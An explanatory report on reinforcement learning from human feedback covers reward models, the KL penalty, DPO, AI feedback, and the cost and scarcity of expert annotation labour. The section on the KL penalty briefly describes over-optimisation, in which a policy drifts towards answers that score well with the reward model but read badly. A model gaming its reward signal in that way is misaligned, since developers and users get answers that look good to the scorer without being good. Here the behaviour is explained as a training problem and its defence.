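# The cost of human feedback for reinforcement learning, and whether small language models benefit from it

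## How human judgements are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to summarising text and then to following instructions of every kind. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of ChatGPT's success.

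Human feedback is useful because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. A program can check a sum or test code, but nobody has written one that checks whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite. Almost anyone can read two explanations and pick the clearer one.

That leaves two practical questions. The first is why the feedback costs so much and how far a developer can cut that cost. Training needs large numbers of human judgements, and Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that open research groups cannot afford. The second is which models benefit. The best-known demonstrations involved models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and a model a hundredth of the size may not gain as much from the same labels.

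### What counts as a small model

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a rule of 32 bits of memory per parameter, so the smallest GPT-2 needs about half a gigabyte.

For the question of whether small language models benefit from human feedback, small means roughly 100 million to 3 billion parameters. Developers still do a good deal of work on models of this size. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) covers models of 0.27 to 2.7 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, which suit consumer hardware, with the large commercial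 ones. By comparison, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 900 times the top of the small range, of which 104 billion are active at a time.

### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A language model first learns to continue text. In Lambert's example, such a base model may respond to a question about the capital of France with another question, about the capital of Germany. To make it answer instead, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic recipe, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts.

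Writing answers is slow. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out a more basic problem. For politeness, tone and harmlessness, there is rarely one correct answer that a model could copy.

In the next step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person only has to mark which is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from the PRISM dataset, in which models were asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and suggested checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer. It was more up to date, but it was also longer and more hedged, and the label doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice.

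Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per task by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them carry less information than 36 separate comparisons would. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

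Even these contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### From choices to a score

The reward model turns the choices into a number. It is usually the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, r, for an answer to a prompt. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers with scores r₁ and r₂:

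P(first preferred to second) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the chance that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. (The match with the contractors' 73% is a coincidence. Two people who each pick the better answer 73% of the time will agree on about 61% of pairs.) Scores of 11 and 10 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 gives 88%. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from two separately trained reward models cannot be compared directly.

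Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, which leads to a larger correction.

The formula simplifies people's preferences. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that preferences drift over time, depend on framing, and can be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a circular preference. The single score also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, length and everything else that influenced the person's choice.

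A reward model can be a different size from the language model it is used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models to train language models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so their smallest language model trained on scores from a reward model more than four times its size.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last step, the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. This step uses no human labels; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 unlabelled prompts. Almost all of the cost of human feedback comes from the demonstrations and comparisons.

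The weak point is that the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and does so best on answers like those it trained on. Optimise hard enough and the policy drifts towards answers that score well and read badly, which is over-optimisation. The standard defence is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy π should maximise

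E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer from the policy. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E[ ] averages it over many prompts and answers. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, while π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models match. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the policy change more to increase its reward.

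The trainer subtracts β log(π / π_ref) from each answer's score. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the deduction is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23. Rafailov and colleagues write that this penalty keeps the policy among answers that the reward model can score accurately, and stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this roughly once a week at Anthropic, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Labels on answers from the current version of the model are called on-policy data. They become outdated as the model changes, so the expense recurs.

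Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same comparisons to train the policy directly, without reinforcement learning. In the best solution to the objective above, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The resulting loss is the reward model's loss with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the score, and minimising it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training, but it does not reduce the cost of collecting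 comparisons.

### People, models and rules as sources of labels

The reward model and DPO can both use any pair of answers with one marked as better, even if no person marked it. Another language model can choose the better answer, often by following guidelines that people wrote, and this is called AI feedback. A rule can also decide, which produces a synthetic preference pair. Lambert's lecture gives two examples: a correct solution to a maths problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and an answer in lower case is preferred to one with capitals if the prompt asked for lower case. Code can label the second kind of pair for free.

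Much of the recent evidence on small models involves no human labels. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) covers five models of 70 million to 410 million parameters and uses a synthetic training signal. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used 647 pairs of better and worse answers about company filings, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 and holding back 98. In 200 of the pairs, the worse answer was a copy of the better one with the name of a software tool swapped at random. In the other 447, the language model GPT-4o-mini made the worse answer by removing the numbers, dates and section references from a good answer and cutting it to roughly half its length.

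Yuan describes such pairs as easy to separate, but few people would say that of the pairs InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about. A small model can learn a consistent pattern from rule-labelled pairs, but this does not show that it can learn human preferences, which involve disagreement and mixed motives. Testing with rule-made labels could also underestimate the benefit of human feedback. A check for lower case carries no information about helpfulness, so a small model that gains little from rule-made labels might have gained more from human ones.

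### What it means for a model to gain

Studies differ in how they measure improvement. The most direct test is to show people answers from before and after training and ask which they prefer. Having a reward model score the answers is cheaper. Researchers can also check whether the model's scores rise on standard tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics or code.

Of these, a higher reward-model score is the weakest evidence, because training directly raises that score. Bai and colleagues tested how reliable it is by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then used one to train the policy and the other to grade it. The two models' scores stayed fairly close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

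Human preferences can also differ from test results. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

An alignment tax is a fall in performance on other tasks caused by training a model to behave as people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found one on reading comprehension and on translation from French, and reduced it by mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues reported "severe" taxes in their smaller models and none on average in their two largest, which is a large part of why it is worth asking whether small models benefit from human feedback. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions against assuming that the loss is unavoidable and argues for measuring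 preference and task performance together.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the human comparisons from Bai and colleagues' project to train models for helpfulness with a selective form of DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 5.6 points on the alignment measure and lost an average of 5.2 points across five general tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 3.4 and lost 2.2.

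Averages like this can hide large differences between tasks. Yuan's model lost about half a point at extracting details from filings, 3.5 points at writing structured commands, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, so the mean loss of about 11 points is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Yuan measured the loss from the model after SFT, whereas Ouyang and colleagues measured from the original GPT-3, so their figure also includes any loss during SFT.

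## What a human comparison costs and how the total grows

Whether gains like these are worth having depends partly on the price of the labels, and most of that price is people's time. The developer pays for the minutes that annotators, the people who do the labelling, spend on each comparison. For a whole set of comparisons,

wages = N × k × (t / 60) × w

Here N is the number of comparisons, k is the number of people who label each one, t is the time per label in minutes, and w is the hourly pay.

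Two examples with invented round numbers show how widely the total can vary. Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons of answers to everyday questions, and annotators paid $50 an hour spend five minutes on each. Each label costs $4.17, so the set costs about $208,000 with one label per comparison or $625,000 with three. If the questions are medical, and doctors paid $180 an hour need 20 minutes to check each pair of answers, a label costs $60 and the set costs $3 million with one label per comparison. The doctors' higher pay multiplies the cost by 3.6, and the extra checking time multiplies it by four.

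Developers pay for several labels per comparison because annotators disagree. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, the majority of three will pick it 84% of the time. Using three annotators triples the wage bill, so labeling 50,000 comparisons this way costs as much in wages as labeling 150,000 comparisons once each.

### From wages to an invoice

Someone also has to write the instructions, recruit and test the annotators, train them and check their work. Developers often pay a vendor to organise this, and some of the labels that arrive are unusable. A fuller estimate is

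total = F + (1 + m) × wages / q

where F is the fixed cost of recruitment, training and checking, m is the vendor's margin as a fraction of wages, and q is the share of labels good enough to keep. If the developer in the first illustration wants 50,000 usable labels but discards a fifth of what it buys, and the vendor adds 40%, the $208,000 becomes about $365,000 before any fixed costs. Both percentages are assumptions.

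In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and the vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer and the vendor use the early batches to work out what the instructions mean in practice, and the buyer expects to throw away more of these than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the buyer still keeps buying labels until the contract ends, on answers from models it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

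With the same 40% margin, $500,000 would buy about 86,000 labels at the everyday rate in the first illustration, but about 6,000 at the doctors' rate.

The form of the task also affects how long a comparison takes. When the comparison comes at the end of a conversation, the annotator may first have to hold that conversation, and the developer has to keep a model running for it. Annotators often supply more than a choice. In Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic, they marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes. The reward model trained only on which answer they preferred, so the extra detail took time but added nothing to that training signal.

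### Published prices for a label

The best-known estimate comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which puts a human comparison at $0.67 and an AI comparison at $0.06, based on 2023 price lists. The task was to compare two summaries of a Reddit post, and the post and summaries together averaged 304 words. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, which gives $0.67. For the AI comparison, the team assumed two passes through GPT-4, with the summaries swapped the second time because their order can affect the model's choice.

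At Google's rate, a comparison with 2,000 words to read would cost $4.38, close to the $4.17 in the first illustration.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) report in *Peering Through Preferences* that they spent about $1,000 on 6,000 labels, or about 17 cents each. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $18 an hour. At that wage, the total pays for an average of 33 seconds per label, which is feasible because the answers averaged about 50 words. The labels included 2,000 comparisons, covering 500 pairs of answers with four workers assigned to each pair. The other 4,000 were ratings of single answers.

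The team considered human labels too expensive to collect in bulk, even at 17 cents each, so it trained its reward models on about 71,000 labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which cost $750. It then spent $1,000 on human judgements of the finished models. Developers tend to leave out this evaluation cost when they think about the price of feedback, but a team has to pay for human comparisons to find out whether people prefer its new model.

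*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team at Tencent paid three annotators a total of ¥6.3 (about 90 US cents) to compare each pair of answers. AI labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo cost ¥0.32 for a prompt with nine answers, which make 36 pairs. The paper puts the human cost of the same prompt at about ¥150, although 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥227. On either figure, human labels cost several hundred times as much. At these rates, labelling the project's 18,500 prompts would cost about ¥6,000 with AI and at least ¥2.8 million with human annotators, but the AI labels agreed with human evaluators on only 59% of the pairs the team checked.

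These prices are a poor guide to the cost of expert work. Most people can judge a summary of a Reddit post after one reading, but someone comparing two answers about a drug interaction may have to look up the doses, and the people qualified to do that can earn high wages elsewhere. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate omits annotator training and the difference in price between experts and crowd workers. The doctors in the second illustration earn ten times as much per hour as Bansal's workers and take 36 times as long per label, so each of their labels costs 360 times as much.

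### What experts can earn in 2026

Contractors in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines once did much of the industry's labelling, for pennies per task. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a shift towards people with PhDs, who write down the steps they take to solve a problem. Laboratories wanted this material for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By 2024 some companies were hiring lawyers to label data, which William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, described to Fortune (2024) as "a crazy use of legal hours".

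AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles hourly rates from the job boards of the companies that recruit annotators. For 4 December 2026, it gives these medians for the highest- and lowest-paying platforms in each field:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
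| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay varies more by platform than by field. Part of the difference between platforms comes from where they hire, but it remains large among jobs open to US residents. Among those jobs, the median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Across all kinds of work and all countries, the median was $50 an hour and typical pay ran from $35 to $150, according to the AITraining.jobs front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*.

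Some individual offers are higher, as in EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (October 2026). The article also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour of data work as another contractor earned in a week.

These are all advertised rates, not what annotators earn or what laboratories pay vendors, whose prices must also cover recruitment, checking and profit. The advertisements include many kinds of work besides comparisons. AITraining.jobs also offers to find experts and run projects for AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the market it measures.

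### What laboratories spend

Developers disclose little about the cost of their preference data. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. The largest recent sets of human preferences released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

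Most estimates of the total come from people who sell data or invest in companies that sell it. Garrett Lord, chief executive of the vendor Handshake, told Perrigo in June 2025 that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data. *Feeding the machine*, a press feature, cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for all laboratories in 2025, most of it from about five companies. Five companies spending $1 billion each would make up only half of that total, so either at least one estimate is imprecise or the estimates count different things.

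Company accounts are better evidence. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that the vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% ($559 million) came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Gross revenue is what Mercor took in before paying its contractors, so it is closer to what customers spend than profit would be.

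It is hard to tell how much of this money goes to comparisons, because laboratories also buy written solutions, prompts, and reinforcement learning tasks that a program can grade. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, a company called Mechanize pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week, which is about $7,700 in pay per task. Spending on human data could therefore rise steeply while spending on comparisons stayed flat.

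### Labelling against computing

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the major labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. The revenue figure includes everything those companies sold. The computing figure covers the final training runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and excludes earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

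A laboratory's whole computing bill is much bigger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026. Lord's figure of $1 billion a year for human data is about an eighteenth of that over six months. The comparison is crude, because Lord was speaking a year earlier and the computing bill presumably includes the cost of serving customers. But the gap is so large that labels are unlikely to be the largest item in a big laboratory's budget, though they may well cost more than the final run that uses them.

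Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the text that 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 first learned from. They put it at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of the training run. That text consists of books, academic papers, code and social media posts, and developers seldom pay the people who wrote it. The estimate does not cover preference labels, which are a much smaller amount of data but which developers do have to pay for.

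### Why the bill recurs

A reward model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from the answers that people judged. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". One remedy is to periodically train a new reward model on answers from the latest policy. With AI labels, retraining mainly takes time, but with human labels it also requires buying more labels from the vendor.

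Lambert points out that developers use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data than elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where it refers to the most recent version of the policy. Answers from the current family of models are close enough, so a developer can use one batch of labels for several rounds of training. Moving to a different family of models is a stronger reason to buy new labels than updating the current model. Meta collected its preference data for the Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

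Collecting comparisons in several rounds doesn't necessarily raise the wages. If a developer split the 50,000 everyday comparisons into five rounds of 10,000, the wages would still be $208,000, though the developer would have to keep annotators available and recalibrate them between rounds. But if five successive models each needed 50,000 new comparisons, the wages would come to just over $1 million.

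Human-written demonstrations for SFT stay useful longer than comparisons because they don't depend on what an earlier version of the model wrote. Lambert notes that this makes buying them less time-sensitive. A demonstration takes longer to produce than a comparison, but a developer can reuse it on the next base model.

Some labels go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the facts change. For example, an election can change which of two answers about a country's president is better. Alex Ratner, chief executive of the labelling company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that customers have to relabel data over time, and that data work can take up 80% of their time and AI budget. His company sells labelling, so the 80% figure may be high.

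### Why small developers feel it more

The wage formula does not depend on the size of the model, because an annotator takes about as long to compare two answers of a given length from a model with 1 billion parameters as from one with 100 billion. Computing costs, however, rise steeply with size.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens costs about $10,000. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens costs about $16 million. The $208,000 for everyday comparisons is 20 times the first figure and 1.3% of the second.

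The imbalance is even greater for a developer who starts from someone else's trained model, because only the last steps of training need computing. In one of Zhu and Kang's examples, the SkyRL-SQL project spent $360 on computing to train a model to write database queries. They estimate that its 600 training examples cost about $60,000 to produce, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, which used $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples, they estimate that human labels would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Both estimates assume $100 per example, and the examples are problems with checkable answers, so a comparison might cost far less. At $10 per example, the labels would still cost about 17 times as much as the computing for SkyRL-SQL and about three times as much for MiniMax-M1.

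A large laboratory can spread the cost of human comparisons over several models. Ouyang and colleagues used them to train three sizes of InstructGPT, the largest more than 100 times the size of the smallest. A developer with one small model has to recover the whole cost from that model.

Small buyers often get worse terms as well. Annotators are in limited supply, and Lambert writes that vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. New customers may have to wait, and buyers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. Under the standard contract, the buyer often can't release what it makes from the data, which is a problem for anyone building an open model. Vendors may discount the first batches, but these are the ones a first-time buyer is most likely to waste.

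Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or an existing reward model and buy no human labels. At the 6 cents that Lee and colleagues estimated, 50,000 AI comparisons cost $3,000. Most small developers could not afford the doctors' comparisons in the second illustration. Even a developer with $3 million to spend would need 16,667 hours of doctors' time, or about 69 doctors working 40 hours a week throughout a six-week contract.

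## Limits on experts' time and willingness to annotate

A project with $3 million for doctors' comparisons must still find 69 doctors who are free for 40 hours a week and want the job. Higher pay can draw qualified people away from other work, but it can't increase the number of cardiologists within a six-week contract.

Most published figures on experts' hours come from projects that test models, because developers say little about how they collect training labels. A test may need a few thousand judgements and a training set tens of thousands, so any shortage of experts' time in testing should be worse in training.

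### Few people are qualified

Some medical answers need a specialist to judge them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had practising US physicians compare AI answers to questions that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The researchers matched physicians to questions by specialty, but those who took part covered only 620 of the 3,600 sampled questions and 30 of the 36 specialties.

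*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Task writers needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those selected had 14 years' experience on average. OpenAI then had to find more experts in the same occupations to grade the results.

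Some requests are for much narrower expertise. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) lists recent postings from the vendor Mercor for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a physician with experience of Rwanda's primary care system.

In other fields there are more applicants than jobs. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. It describes a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had steady work for a year, until the models improved and his project ended. After that he could find only requests for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and he had been out of work for five months. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. Laboratories run short of particular specialists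 at particular times, and one that wanted chemists last month may now want only organic chemists.

### Each expert has few spare hours

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit participants for Feng and colleagues' study. Only 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) finished, although those who finished were paid. They averaged about eight comparisons each on the OpenEvidence questions, or roughly 17 minutes of work at the median of 127 seconds per comparison.

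Responses to a cold email are weak evidence of how many doctors would annotate for $180 an hour, because many recipients may never have opened it. Still, at the same rates, a developer would have to email more than half a million physicians to collect 50,000 comparisons. Interest in the product also seems to matter, since 2.4% of physicians who already used OpenEvidence responded, compared with 1.3% of those who had never had an account.

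The alternative is to ask a few experts to annotate a lot. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), nine physicians took on 1,000 items each. Every item contained five AI answers to a question, so each physician had about 5,000 answers to judge. At one minute per answer, that would take 83 hours, or about two full working weeks on top of a medical job.

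Some projects save experts' time by giving them only the work that nobody else can do. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) relied on one senior physician, an unpaid volunteer with 15 years' experience, to judge whether a sample of simulated consultations was medically plausible. Language-processing researchers turned her comments into instructions for regenerating the implausible ones, and eight trained volunteers checked the remaining details of every session. The 11 clinicians who validated *PhysicianBench* (2026) checked that the test for each case matched the answer a specialist had already given in a real consultation, so they did not have to work out the answer themselves. This second approach requires a good existing answer, which a developer collecting comparisons of new answers usually doesn't have.

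### Hard answers take a long time to check

The 127 seconds in Feng and colleagues' study is near the bottom of the range for expert work. In that time, each physician read a question and two answers, then rated the pair on five dimensions, including accuracy and ease of verification. This left little time to look anything up, so most of these judgements probably rest on what the physician already knew.

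*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, allotted one physician 30 minutes to create each case and two others 15 minutes each to review it. The 80 cases took about 80 physician-hours. The project's AI grader made about 7,300 judgements an hour.

GDPval comparisons took graders more than an hour each on average. The tasks take a professional about seven hours, and a grader has to read the request, open as many as 17 reference files, study the finished documents and write a detailed justification. The design called for nine comparisons per task for each AI model. Across 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a year of full-time work at an hour each. Graders could rank several pieces of work at once, which should save some reading.

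Even after spending this much time, experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about the same as the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. Feng and colleagues counted two physicians as agreeing if their ratings were within one point on a five-point scale, and still found only 74% to 77% agreement. After correction for chance, the physicians' agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on ease of verification, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

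Some disagreement between experts is legitimate, but collecting several labels per comparison to account for it takes several times as much of their limited time.

### Why professionals take the work, and why they leave

Many qualified people are willing to annotate. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or less than three hours' pay at the $50 an hour median for advertised jobs, so many of them probably work part-time or irregularly.

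Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the kinds of people who take annotation work: laid-off professionals, writers without enough work, employees adding a second income, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a job. Some of them like it. Katya enjoyed her first project for Mercor, which paid well and involved writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists for judging answers. Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

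Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. Interruptions like this come partly from the way labs develop models. For example, a lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of data from chemists. The work then stops while the lab trains on the batch and looks at the result. The lab may then order more, ask for something different or change vendor.

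Vendors respond by keeping more people available than they need, since an idle contractor costs them nothing. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

Conditions also tend to get worse as a project goes on. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. Mercor once ended a $21-an-hour project for Meta that had about 5,000 workers, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Human Resources Director recounts a Guardian interview with a woman who rated Google's AI answers. Her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words.

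Software called Insightful tracked the working time of Chris, a former television producer, to the second, and Mercor could dock his pay for time the software classed as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI to do the work. But Chris, afraid of losing his place, began switching the tracker off and working unpaid, so the recorded hours understated how long his tasks took. Another worker had to write requests that a model would fail. When her target time dropped from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the tracker, used chatbots to make her requests harder, and used another to make the writing sound human. Her client, which was paying for human expertise, received work partly written by AI.

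Some experts are also uneasy about the purpose of the work. Futurism quotes Katie Williams, a video editor who rates clips for Mercor and jokes with friends that she is training AI to take her job. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, found that the model no longer needed her corrections after about a week. She came to feel she was making it "more of a monster" and left for a job in sales. Others share the unease but stay because they need the money.

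These interviews were with a few dozen people, many of them writers and other creative workers whose usual jobs had disappeared, and people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are among 30,000 contractors, but they do suggest that vendors have most power over people with few alternatives. A practising cardiologist has plenty of alternatives, and so has little reason to respond immediately to a 7 p.m. message about new tasks.

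### What happens when attention runs short

Tired or hurried annotators still produce labels, and a careless label looks the same as a careful one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat careless labels as coin flips. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but 30% of the labels are coin flips. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the comparisons.

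A reward model trained on enough of these labels would still rank the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores would be 0.9 points instead of 1.4. A's lead over an even split also shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21, so the developer needs about twice as many labels to detect it as reliably. Buying more labels is expensive, but it solves the problem as long as the errors are random.

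Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's ratings are often inconsistent. They looked for contradictions in two sets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. PRISM covers conversations with chatbots, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One person in PluriHarms rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When two prompts in PluriHarms meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six.

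The errors were also biased in one direction. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. More labels from the same mix of people would not fix this bias, because it shifts the average itself.

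It is less clear which verdict is right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so people who stay near the top of the scale could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

The 18.6% figure is also weak evidence about experts. The study didn't compare professionals with other people, and its evidence on PluriHarms comes from seven pairs of similar prompts about harm, where people's values matter as much as their knowledge. A pharmacist may be much more consistent than the public in judging whether a dose is safe without being more consistent in judging whether a refusal is rude.

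Fatigue doesn't fully explain the contradictions either. They persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, and age, politics, personality and similar traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Developers therefore can't screen out inconsistent annotators at recruitment and have to check the labels as they come in.

Experts may be biased towards longer answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, experts favoured each of the four AI systems on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, even GPT-5.5, which did worst overall. The longer answers may have been more accurate, but length is also the easiest thing to notice in two minutes, and a reward model trained on such choices could learn to favour it.

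### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Reading carefully takes time, and the buyer can't see whether the annotator did it. Suppose a label pays $4 and takes five minutes to do properly or one minute to guess. A careful annotator earns $48 an hour and a guesser earns $240. An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, but someone paid by the hour can still click at random.

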